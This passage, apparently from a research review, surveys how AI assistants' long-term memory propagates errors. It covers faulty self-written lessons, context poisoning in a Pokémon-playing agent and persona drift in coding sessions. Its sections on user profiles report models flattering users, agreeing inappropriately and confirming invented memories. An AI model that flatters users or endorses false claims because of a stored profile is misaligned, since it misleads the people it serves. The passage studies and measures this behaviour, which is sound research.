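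The last column is the most informative for the memory cycle because it estimates the write-back probability $w$ from the previous section, the chance that a false statement by the assistant becomes a new memory entry. With that section's invented rates of survival, retrieval and repetition, a $w$ of 0.19 gives a multiplier of 0.98 and a $w$ of 0.55 gives 1.03, so the measured range includes the point at which errors begin to multiply. This shows that write-back is common enough to matter, but it doesn't show that errors multiply in any of these systems, because the other rates are invented. Chen and colleagues also wrote the false claims to resemble real memories.

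The systems that stored fewer false claims also tended to store less overall. Memobase ignored most of the false claims but also missed 85 per cent of the listed items, while MemOS had the best coverage and stored the most false claims. Several researchers behind HaluMem also helped develop MemOS.

These rates describe systems from 2025, and some newer ones do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports 95.66 per cent accuracy for one of its extraction models on the same test, and another stored 96.57 per cent of the listed items. But *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which checks changes to memory with a separate verifier, stored 56.73 per cent of the listed items and missed almost half of the necessary updates. The system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) came first on several measures in the version of the test with long histories, but not on accuracy or resistance to false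 claims. All three sets of results come from the systems' developers. An audit discussed in the section on curation found that about a fifth of memory writes lacked support.

### Decay more often than amplification

Xiao et al. and Jiang et al. show that a stored error can persist and that it changes later answers. In experiments that followed the error over time, its influence mostly decayed. The clearest exception was an error that stayed in a separate entry but did not grow.

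Amplification could have appeared as growing effects on ordinary replies and on the model's preference, but both effects shrank over the twelve turns. The test used only one planted error, two small models and a simulated user, and twelve turns may be too few to reveal the gradual damage over many rewrites that some experiments with agents' lessons have found. The memory measure in the experiment with four versions could not show amplification because it began at its maximum. It recorded only whether the error was present, so a store with five copies counted the same as a store with one.

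## Experiments in which agents keep rewriting their own lessons

In the previous experiments, researchers planted the errors. An agent that keeps notes on its own work can also introduce errors itself whenever it condenses those notes. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes how false notes misled an agent playing the video game Pokémon Blue.

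### False notes in a game of Pokémon

An independent developer built the agent around Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software described the state of the game to the model and turned the model's replies into button presses. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the agent condensed the summaries again. It also kept a list of goals, from the main one down to contingency plans. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini checked the same text for mistakes.

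False statements about the game got into the summaries and goals, a problem Google's researchers call context poisoning. The agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals, and correcting the notes could take a very long time. When a guard blocked its way, the agent planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that he would move. At other times it let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to the nearest healing station, although this costs the player half their money.

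Some false beliefs came from the model's training. The agent spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard, although tea exists only in a later remake of the game. In a second run, the model was told to play as if it were new to the game, and it avoided several such errors. The researchers blame the agent's fixations partly on its goal-setting and partly on the second copy of Gemini meant to catch mistakes.

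This account is good evidence that false notes can persist in a working agent and change what it does. But it includes no count of the false notes and no comparison with a run that had correct notes, so it doesn't show how much time the agent lost to them or whether repeated condensing made them worse.

### Correct solutions turned into faulty lessons

If everything an agent reads is correct, any error in its lessons must come from the way it writes them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The model sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule changes certain shapes, for instance by recolouring the largest one. The model answers with a short program, which software checks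 on further grids.

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but in the detailed results this is roughly the share the model still solved.

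The starting score of 100 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had already solved. A model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time, with or without memory. A wider test reduces this problem by using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. The researchers repeated that whole experiment ten times.

| Lessons in memory | Average share solved | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
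|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The drop of about 17 points between the first and tenth rounds is the firmest result, because the choice of puzzles cannot explain it and the averages varied by only about 5 points from run to run.

After one round, the average success rate had hardly changed, but the model could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles in any of its ten runs. It solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time. The lessons apparently made some puzzles easier and prevented the model from solving others. By the tenth round, its success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to about 64 per cent.

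### One large update or many small ones

The order and size of the updates affected the results even when the solutions were the same. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the solutions and writes its lessons once. In streamed consolidation, it updates the lessons after each puzzle or small batch, as an assistant in daily use would have to. GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 puzzles with one-pass lessons and 10 with streamed lessons. Over ten repeats, the gap was smaller, with averages of 70.0 per cent for one-pass lessons and 55.8 per cent for streamed lessons. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, streaming lowered performance by between 17 and 38 points.

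Zhang and colleagues also tested the lessons on 50 new puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6 per cent of them without memory. After reading 400 other puzzles with their solutions, it solved 43.2 per cent if it had updated its lessons after every puzzle and 59.0 per cent if it had updated them after every 32. Frequent updating therefore lost most of the possible benefit on new puzzles but did no clear net harm there, whereas it did harm performance on puzzles that the model could already solve.

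Newer models had the same difficulty when they managed their own memory. The researchers ran four models in OpenCode, a coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its notes.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose at first and then fell. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory, so its notes helped overall, but GPT-5.5 finished 10 points below its own score without memory.

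These declines may partly reflect chance, because the best of several scores would usually exceed the last one even if the memory had stayed equally good. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle out of 50 above its score without memory. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 22 points that GLM and DeepSeek lost. It may also explain part of the declines in the seven published memory systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, each of which fell from its best score on at least one benchmark.

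The length of the stored text does not explain the losses. When the researchers padded the model's input with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### How a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three faults in the lessons: the model groups tasks that don't belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits a lesson too closely to the examples it has seen.

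Wrong grouping is easiest to see in a run with 19 puzzles of six different kinds. After ten rounds, only one lesson remained in memory, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, delete the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to delete every shape of one colour. Without memory, the model wrote a few lines of code and passed all ten test grids. With the lesson, it mistook the shape it should have deleted for a frame, applied the remaining steps and failed all ten.

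The model could tell the six kinds of puzzle apart. When it could keep solved puzzles instead of turning them into lessons, it eventually stored examples of every kind, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. A model that must write lessons after every batch has to generalise long before that.

Lessons lost their conditions in ALFWorld, where some tasks require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. Early in one run, the lessons mentioned the lamp in connection with these tasks. After GPT-5-nano, a small model, had rewritten the lessons 200 times, 21 of the 38 opened with nearly the same advice, to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. Useful advice had disappeared, such as the tip that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. The largest model that used these lessons, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41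 of the 48 tasks with the original list, 22 with the final one, and 19 with no lessons.

The lamp rule is a clear case of amplification, because it became both broader and more frequent. It spread through consolidation alone, not through the agent's behaviour. Each rewrite added records from a fixed pool of successful tasks, so no agent misled by the rule contributed to the next version. A rewrite can also drop one error and introduce others, which explains how single errors can fade from a summary, as they did in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, while the summary as a whole gets worse.

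Rewriting can also improve a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) traces another desk-lamp lesson in ALFWorld, which began as a concrete instruction and became more general after gaining support from tasks with different objects. In the same run, the agent failed to find an apple and a potato, but after later successes it attributed the early failures in its memory to the effort of searching. These are selected examples from one run, but they show that new results can correct an old interpretation. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons repaired them and kept their useful content, as one would expect if a missing condition had caused the harm.

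The model overfitted when it practised on only one kind of puzzle. Its lessons still worked on the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

Mistakes in the agent's own work can become lessons too. In one run, GPT-5.4 also read its failed attempts and their wrong outputs, which the researchers hoped would help it remove bad lessons. Instead, it mistook a recurring fragment of faulty code for a deliberate technique and wrote a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. None of the puzzles had such a rule, yet two of the five lessons in the final store described it. An error reproduces when a false lesson causes a wrong answer and that answer leads to another false lesson. This run shows the second step, but it does not establish that an earlier false lesson caused the wrong answer.

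### Which part of an update does the damage

During an update, the model condenses new material while reading its old lessons, which it may also edit. Each of these steps could cause errors. Zhang and colleagues separated them by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or change. Every version received the same puzzles in the same order and updated its memory after each puzzle. The table shows the share of the 50 unseen puzzles that each version solved after 400 updates.

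| What the model may do with its lessons | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite them in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons: raw log of correct solutions | 76.6% |

These figures do not clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it raised the score by 6.8 points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs of the rewriting version. Hiding the old lessons raised the score by another 20 points, which suggests that they influenced how the model interpreted new solutions, even though those solutions were correct. The three intermediate versions have no published measure of variation, so their exact order is uncertain. When the model updated its lessons only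 after every eight puzzles, hiding the old ones no longer helped.

The effect of hiding old lessons is still important evidence for a self-reinforcing process. Wang and colleagues had observed that faulty lessons often derive from other faulty lessons, but could not rule out that hard tasks caused both. This experiment kept the tasks the same and changed only whether the model could see its earlier lessons. It counted puzzles solved rather than false lessons, so the link to copied errors remains indirect.

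The raw log did best, but it contained only correct solutions, written as working code, whereas an agent's log normally includes its failures too. When the researchers stored the solutions in ordinary language instead, the model solved 70.4 per cent, almost the same as with lessons written without access to the old ones. Much of the raw log's advantage over those lessons may therefore come from code that the model could reuse directly.

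When the model kept rewriting its lessons, it solved 51.8 per cent after 100 puzzles, 41.0 per cent after 200 and 43.2 per cent after 400. The damage did not accelerate in the way Colaco and Lahjouji predict from rate-distortion theory.

A different prompt recovered part of the lost accuracy. With lessons that had been through ten rounds of updates, an automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent. The best prompt presented each lesson as a tentative hint and told the model to ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning from the examples. The section on curation examines selective storage and deletion, a more direct remedy, and the section on read-only access covers a design that discards each lesson after use.

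### Collapse in a single step

A memory can also lose most of its contents at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps. The agent used a memory system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all the notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it achieved without notes.

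The researchers call this context collapse. Their system, ACE, stores notes as separate items, and ordinary software merges small changes into the list so that no single rewrite can erase everything.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in ALFWorld when one update merged 50 lessons into one. The three models that used the lessons then completed 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, though still more than without memory. In the same team's AppWorld tests, ACE also fell from its best score, by 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. Storing lessons as separate items may prevent a sudden collapse but not a gradual decline.

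### Ten nights in which rewriting helped

In *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), by contrast, repeated rewriting seemed to improve recall. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its memory each night. After the tenth night, it correctly answered 76 per cent of the questions about what users had told it, compared with 14 per cent without the nightly rewrite.

However, the version without rewriting kept only the most recent turns of the day, not the full conversations, cut to the same size limit as the rewritten memory. That limit rose from 19,500 tokens on the first night to 117,000 on the tenth, while the ten days together came to about 1.3 million. By the end, the memory contained less than a tenth of the conversations, so recall of 14 per cent is unsurprising. Zou shows that a summary of many days is far more useful than an excerpt of the same length from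 the last day. The puzzle experiments compared lessons with a complete record that fitted into the model's input. The two results are compatible, because a full record can be better than a summary but too long to use.

Zou's agent also updated its memory only ten times, rather than hundreds of times, and read a whole day of conversations before each update. Any item the model did not mention stayed unchanged. In the puzzle experiments, larger batches and limits on editing reduced the damage. But Zou also used a stronger model and asked mostly for facts rather than rules, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most. Facts from the first days were no harder to recall than recent ones, although ten nights may be too few to reveal gradual loss.

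The nightly rewrite was much less reliable when the conversations contained plausible errors. In some runs, Zou replaced details in 40 per cent of the turns with plausible wrong ones before the model read them, and recall fell to 60 per cent. In others, passages from *Moby-Dick* replaced or interrupted the same share of turns, and average recall did not fall. The model recognised the stray text and left it out, but it stored the plausible errors as facts.

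Even when at least one turn still contained the correct detail, the agent answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly if another turn had a plausible error, compared with 75 per cent when nothing had been changed. By contrast, in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, correct information elsewhere in memory had prevented most wrong answers. One possible reason is that Zou's agent encountered the conflicting versions while writing its memory and could discard the correct one for good, whereas Jiang's assistant still had both when it answered.

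### From puzzles to people

In puzzles and household simulations, researchers can tell whether an error comes from the lesson an agent wrote or from the experience behind it. They know the right answer, can supply flawless examples and can test every version of the memory on the same tasks. With real users, a wrong entry might come from a careless summary, an ambiguous remark or a change in the user's life, and there is often no known right answer to check it against.

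Similar faults could plausibly occur in notes about people. A model that merges unrelated episodes might attribute a brother's taste in music to the user, as Gemini can. A model could also shorten "prefers short answers at work" to "prefers short answers", or describe a user as an anxious person based on a few weeks of exam stress. But the puzzle scores do not show how common such errors are, because a fact about a user is often simpler to store than a rule, and products update their memories on different schedules.

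A faulty lesson about puzzles may also be easier to detect than a faulty user profile. The examples in each new puzzle can contradict the lesson, and the program fails if the model follows it anyway. A wrong description of a user can produce a fluent, agreeable reply that nothing in the conversation contradicts. If the description is flattering, the user may even welcome it.

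## Experiments on stored user profiles and flattery

Suppose a user shows an assistant an essay about time, and the assistant politely calls the main idea original. The memory process then adds "An unusually original thinker" to the user profile. A month later, the user shares a draft of a new theory of gravity that cites no physicists and asks whether to leave a job to finish it. A model with no information about the user would probably take the missing citations as a sign that the user has not read the field, while a model with the entry in its input may take them as a sign of independent thinking. The compliment has become a premise of the later conversation, and the profile doesn't show that it was based on a single essay.

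The case is invented, but it shows how a profile can push a model towards agreeing with the user. A profile records what users believe and how they see themselves, and the software gives it to the model so that replies will suit them. A model can tailor a reply by explaining something at the right level, or by raising the objection most likely to persuade that user. Repeating the user's opinion or self-image is much easier and also looks like personalisation.

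In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of mirroring. Agreement sycophancy flatters the user's self-image, for instance by telling them they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy presents a subject from the user's point of view, perhaps without openly agreeing.

An inferred trait can also be hard to remove. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which models updated a structured memory of a user over eight rounds, with separate fields for direct observations, preferences, personality traits, demographic details and predictions. The instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicted them. The researchers acknowledge that this rule favours accumulation, but chose it because deployed memory systems also tend to keep existing entries. Compliments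 would be especially likely to remain in memory under this rule, because users seldom tell an assistant that they are not, for example, original.

### Advice based on two weeks of conversation

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of sycophancy with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 students at 11 American colleges each asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then used a model to condense each student's conversation into a memory profile.

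To measure agreement, they chose ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases in which the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each case so that any student might have asked it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's conversation, and with a student's memory profile. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it did not suggest at all that the user was at fault.

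| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

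For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. This is surprising because the profile contains less information about the user, although a model may find a condensed profile easier to use. Unlike the conversation, the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have had more influence than the information about the user. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it did not test the instruction with an empty profile or the profile without the instruction.

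Agreement also rose when the researchers put unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks before the question, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. The rise was 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's figures deserve less weight because it often produced gibberish after a long context, and the researchers excluded 38 per cent of the students' conversations and 55 per cent of the unrelated ones from its results.

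GPT 5.1 was the only model that did not become significantly more agreeable when given either the conversation or the profile. It was still often sycophantic, finding no fault with the user in 41 per cent of its replies even without context.

To test perspective sycophancy, the study had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini propose and explain government policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, without knowing which one drew on their conversation. On average, the conversation made no significant difference. But when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale than when it could not infer them. A profile that records political opinions would give the model that information at the start of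 every later session, but this part of the study used conversations, not profiles.

### The same questions with memory switched off

OpenAI has said that memory sometimes worsens ChatGPT's sycophancy. An assistant might flatter a user even without memory, so measuring how much memory adds requires asking the same questions with memory on and off. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *PersistBench*.

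Their benchmark has 200 sycophancy cases, each with 4 to 16 memories and a question that calls for an objective answer. In an invented example, a memory might record that the user thinks pension funds are for people without conviction, and the question might be how to invest a first bonus. Eighteen models answered each question three times. A case counted as a failure if the model deferred to the stored belief in any of its three answers. The median failure rate was 97.8 per cent.

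This rate is a poor guide to how often assistants flatter people in daily use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made three models fail, then checked the best candidates on three other models. Counting the worst of three replies raised the rate further. For GPT-5.2, which had the lowest rate, it rose from 36 per cent with one reply to 59 per cent.

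For the control, five models, including the best and worst performers, answered all 200 questions again without the memories. Their average failure rate was about 30 per cent, so memory caused a large share of the failures but not all of them. The researchers caution that the judge, also a language model, saw the user's memories in both conditions, so it may have marked a reply as deferring to a stored belief that the answering model had never seen. If so, the true failure rate without memory is lower and the effect of memory larger. However, switching memory off probably helped more than it would with ordinary questions, because the search had selected questions on which models failed with memory.

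In a further control, the researchers kept the questions from 50 sampled cases but replaced the memories with those from other cases. The sycophancy failure rate fell to between 6 and 42 per cent, depending on the model. Memories about somebody else therefore did much less harm than memories that included a belief relevant to the question.

Sycophancy prompted by stored memories is hard to filter out, partly because the entry that invites flattery is often one that any sensible filter would keep as relevant. When a separate model selected which memories to pass on, irrelevant memories intruded less often, but the average rate of sycophancy hardly changed. A strict filter based on similarity of meaning cut sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, but the models then failed on 97 per cent of the questions that required a memory, up from 20 per cent.

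Pulipaka and colleagues also compared failure rates across kinds of memory. Cases that invited the model to confirm the user's self-image, as the entry about the original thinker would, had an average failure rate of 94.9 per cent. The rates were 92.4 per cent for stated beliefs and 92.0 per cent for claims of expertise. All three are so close to the maximum that their order means little.

### False facts, moral disputes and invented memories

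Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, treat sycophancy as one of three ways in which an assistant can overuse memory. It can also bring up personal details that have nothing to do with the question, or give nearly the same answer to different questions. Their benchmark divides sycophancy into three subtypes:

- **Fact-level:** the assistant accepts a false statement that the user makes or implies.
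- **Value-level:** the assistant takes the user's side in a moral or social dispute, whatever the circumstances.
- **Memory-level:** the assistant confirms something about the user's past that is not in its memory.

The researchers based the questions on long conversations involving 20 people. Each model answered without memory and with each of four memory systems. A language model scored the replies, and the table shows the results on a scale from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance). Ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring memory system to the highest.

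| Model | Memory | False facts | Moral disputes | Invented memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Off | 81 | 83 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | On | 38–44 | 43–51 | 22–27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 89 | 88 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 56–62 | 56–67 | 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 92 | 94 | 37 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 52–60 | 50–60 | 17–27 |

The last column matters most for the memory cycle. All three models did worse there with every memory system than without one, although memory ought to help. For example, if a user mentions a prize their essay never won, an assistant with a memory store can look for the prize and find nothing. If the assistant instead confirms the prize, the conversation contains a false claim that both sides have endorsed, and the next summary may record it.

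Hu and colleagues report that systems which summarise the user's character lead to more overuse of memory overall than plain retrieval of stored text. The pattern is less clear for sycophancy. With GPT-4o-mini, plain retrieval scored 38.6 on false facts, and MemOS, one of the more elaborate systems, scored 39.2. Summarising may therefore not be necessary for the effect.

Memory seems to make models more agreeable even when it is inaccurate. In a separate recall test with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored only 6 out of 100, while MemOS scored 78. Yet Mem0 reduced the model's resistance to false facts from 81 to 44, almost as much as MemOS did. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the questions with another person's memories, so their results don't show whether the content of the memory or its mere presence made the models more agreeable.

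### The user's own profile and somebody else's

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) generated 3,298 messages from 953 invented users. Each message was designed to get a model to agree with the user. Fourteen models answered the messages with no profile, with a one-paragraph profile of the user, and with the profile of a very different person. The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning that the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction or caution.

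The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22 to about 29 per cent. Another user's profile raised it by 0.35 points, which could be due to chance. All fourteen models became more sycophantic with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Together with the exchanged memories in PersistBench, this is good evidence that the content of a profile matters. Jain and colleagues could still be right about the instruction to personalise. The instruction may determine how strongly a model relies on the profile, while the content determines which opinions and traits it mirrors. Both experiments included Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose agreement rose by 45 points when the profile came with the instruction, and by no more than 21.4 points in the Meta experiment, which supplied the profile alone. The experiments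 also used different questions, so the instruction is only one possible reason for the gap.

The profile had its strongest effect when the question followed it directly. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 3.87 points after 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions, but by only 1.82 points after an equally long conversation with the user, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information. If a product loads the profile at the start of a session, the profile may influence the first replies in a new chat the most.

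Length alone did not make the models more agreeable. The mathematics, science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found that unrelated conversations raised agreement in some models. Personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user.

The Meta study investigated the effect of profiles separately from preference data, the human choices between replies that developers use in training, though its title might suggest that it traces the effect to those data. In three public datasets, people preferred the more validating reply more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. But the two replies were usually equally validating, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so the datasets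 cannot explain why a profile makes a model more agreeable.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an automated judge to score its replies. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Training with judges told to reward these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training with judges told to reward their opposites. Such training could make a model more likely to give way to users, but the experiment did not test whether it also makes the model more sensitive to a stored profile.

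### From the reply back to the profile

In all four sets of experiments, the researchers fixed the context in advance and examined the reply, so the results show propagation from context to reply. They never fed the models' replies back into memory, so the results don't show whether flattery produces more flattering entries or an old entry has the same effect each time.

The illustrative multiplier from the section on formal models, $m = s + r \cdot a \cdot w$, gives a rough condition for flattering entries to multiply. Suppose that every session loads the profile, so $r = 1$, and that a flattering entry causes 7 extra flattering replies in every 100, roughly as in the Meta study. Suppose also that the memory process turns half of those replies into new flattering entries, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each entry would then produce $1 \times 0.07 \times 0.5 = 0.035$ new ones per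 session, so flattering entries would multiply only if fewer than 3.5 per cent of them disappeared per session. With the 45-point increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the threshold would be 22.5 per cent.

Both thresholds probably make a loop seem more likely than it is. The researchers chose questions that invite flattery, while many real sessions are about recipes or spreadsheets. An agreeable reply also may not repeat the specific compliment stored in the profile. Whether a loop develops depends largely on how often memory processes store praise and how long they keep it, and none of the four studies measured either.

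*Recalling Too Well* (2026) comes closer because it varies what the assistant said in the earlier conversation. The assistant supports a user's mistaken view in one version and objects to it in another. A memory system processes the conversation, and the researchers then measure sycophancy in a later reply.

| Memory system and subject | Sycophancy after support | Sycophancy after objection |
|---|---|---|
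| Zep, moral questions | 24.8% | 15.7% |
| Zep, science questions | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Mem0, moral questions | 43.7% | 42.1% |

With Zep, an agreeable reply in one conversation made an agreeable reply in a later one more likely. This is one pass through the memory cycle, from reply to memory to reply, and it ends before the later reply is stored. The researchers suggest that Zep stores the assistant's attitude as well as the user's claim.

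Sycophancy was far more common with Mem0, but its rate barely depended on what the assistant had said before. Mem0 may have stored mainly the user's claim, which would lead the assistant to agree later whether or not it had endorsed the claim earlier. A high rate of sycophancy is therefore not evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. Sycophancy dropped sharply with every system when users themselves admitted the mistake, which suggests that ordinary conversation can sometimes correct the memory.

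### An experiment that would close the loop

A limited search of the literature found no study that writes a model's own flattering reply into the user profile and then measures the next round, though one may exist. Such an experiment could begin with the entry about the original thinker. In each session, a simulated user would submit a piece of work that human experts had already graded, so that the researchers could compare the assistant's praise with the quality of the work. A memory process would update the profile after every session, except in one version where the profile stays fixed:

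| Version | Flattering entry at the start | What the memory process reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full cycle | Yes | The user's messages and the assistant's replies |
| User's messages only | Yes | The user's messages |
| Fixed profile | Yes | Nothing, because the profile never changes |
| No flattering entry | No | The user's messages and the assistant's replies |

If undeserved praise grew from session to session in the full cycle but stayed level when the profile was fixed, updating the memory would be causing the growth. If the praise grew just as fast when the memory process read only the user's messages, the assistant's replies would not be the cause.

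The researchers need a separate test for whether a flattering entry reproduces itself, because an old entry and a new copy of it can look alike. They could let the entry influence one reply, then delete it before the memory process reads the conversation. If a similar compliment then appeared in the profile more often than in the version without a flattering entry, it must have come from the conversation.

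In the first series, the user's messages should be identical in every version. In a second series, the simulated user could react to the praise and begin to repeat it. This would combine the effect of a stored profile with the effect that Chandra and colleagues modelled, which works through the user's beliefs.

The judge should see the work and the reply but not the profile, which would avoid the uncertainty in PersistBench's control. Another judge could rate how strong the compliment in the profile has become. Each version would need many repetitions. Each run would need dozens of sessions, with ordinary requests between essays, because an entry that goes unused for weeks may disappear before the user submits another essay.

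## Experiments and field reports on drifting personas

An assistant's memory can contain text that describes or reflects the assistant itself, as well as facts about the user. If the assistant once behaves out of character and its memory records this, it may treat the record in a later session as a guide to how it should behave. Experiments show fairly clearly that stored text can bring a persona back, but they offer much less evidence that the persona grows stronger with each round of storing and rereading.

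Researchers use "persona drift" for three different things, which need different measurements:

- **Change within a long conversation.** The assistant's tone or stated preferences shift, although nothing has gone into memory. Researchers ask the same questions at several points and compare the answers with those the model gives after other text of the same length.
- **A persona re-established from stored text.** A new or resumed session takes on a character because of the text it loads. Researchers add, remove or exchange that text and compare the behaviour.
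- **An agent's edits to its own identity file.** Researchers compare the old version with the new one. This shows how the agent's description of itself changed, but it takes a separate test to find out whether its behaviour changed too.

### Long coding sessions

A model asked about its favourite programming language in a new chat may reply that it has no preferences. After hours of work on someone's code, it may name Python and praise the language's quick feedback. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in 57 real sessions donated by 29 people. All the sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are coding agents, and most were programming work. The longest had 2,484 user turns.

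The researchers copied a conversation at a chosen point, put an unrelated question to the model in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). As a control, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. The drift gap is the difference between the two average scores:

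$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$$

A positive gap means the model sounded less like a typical assistant after the real session. The main results come from five questions about coding, such as whether the model gets tired of helping with bugs. A low score therefore reflects a more personal tone, which some users might prefer, rather than harmful behaviour.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns, and 17 of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. The table shows a selection.

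| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A model can have a small gap without keeping to a reserved assistant persona. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, hardly changed, but it already scored low after the filler. Newer models also vary widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

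All 23 models read the same Claude session, so most were reading the output of another company's model. A GPT or Gemini model may simply have picked up the transcript's tone. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how any of the 23 models drifts in response to its own words, the case that matters most for an assistant that rereads its own summaries. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work caused similar shifts, so the effect does not depend on one particular history.

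The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The average gap was only 0.165, and whether it was positive or negative depended on which model did the scoring. The gap had already appeared by the first measurement, about a tenth of the way through a session, and then declined slightly. If the model's out-of-character replies had reinforced one another, the gap should have grown.

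### What compaction did to the drift

Summarising the older part of a conversation, or compaction, could either remove a persona shift or make it worse. Ding and colleagues measured the drift gap before and after each of the 169 compactions in the donated sessions and found an average change of −0.03.

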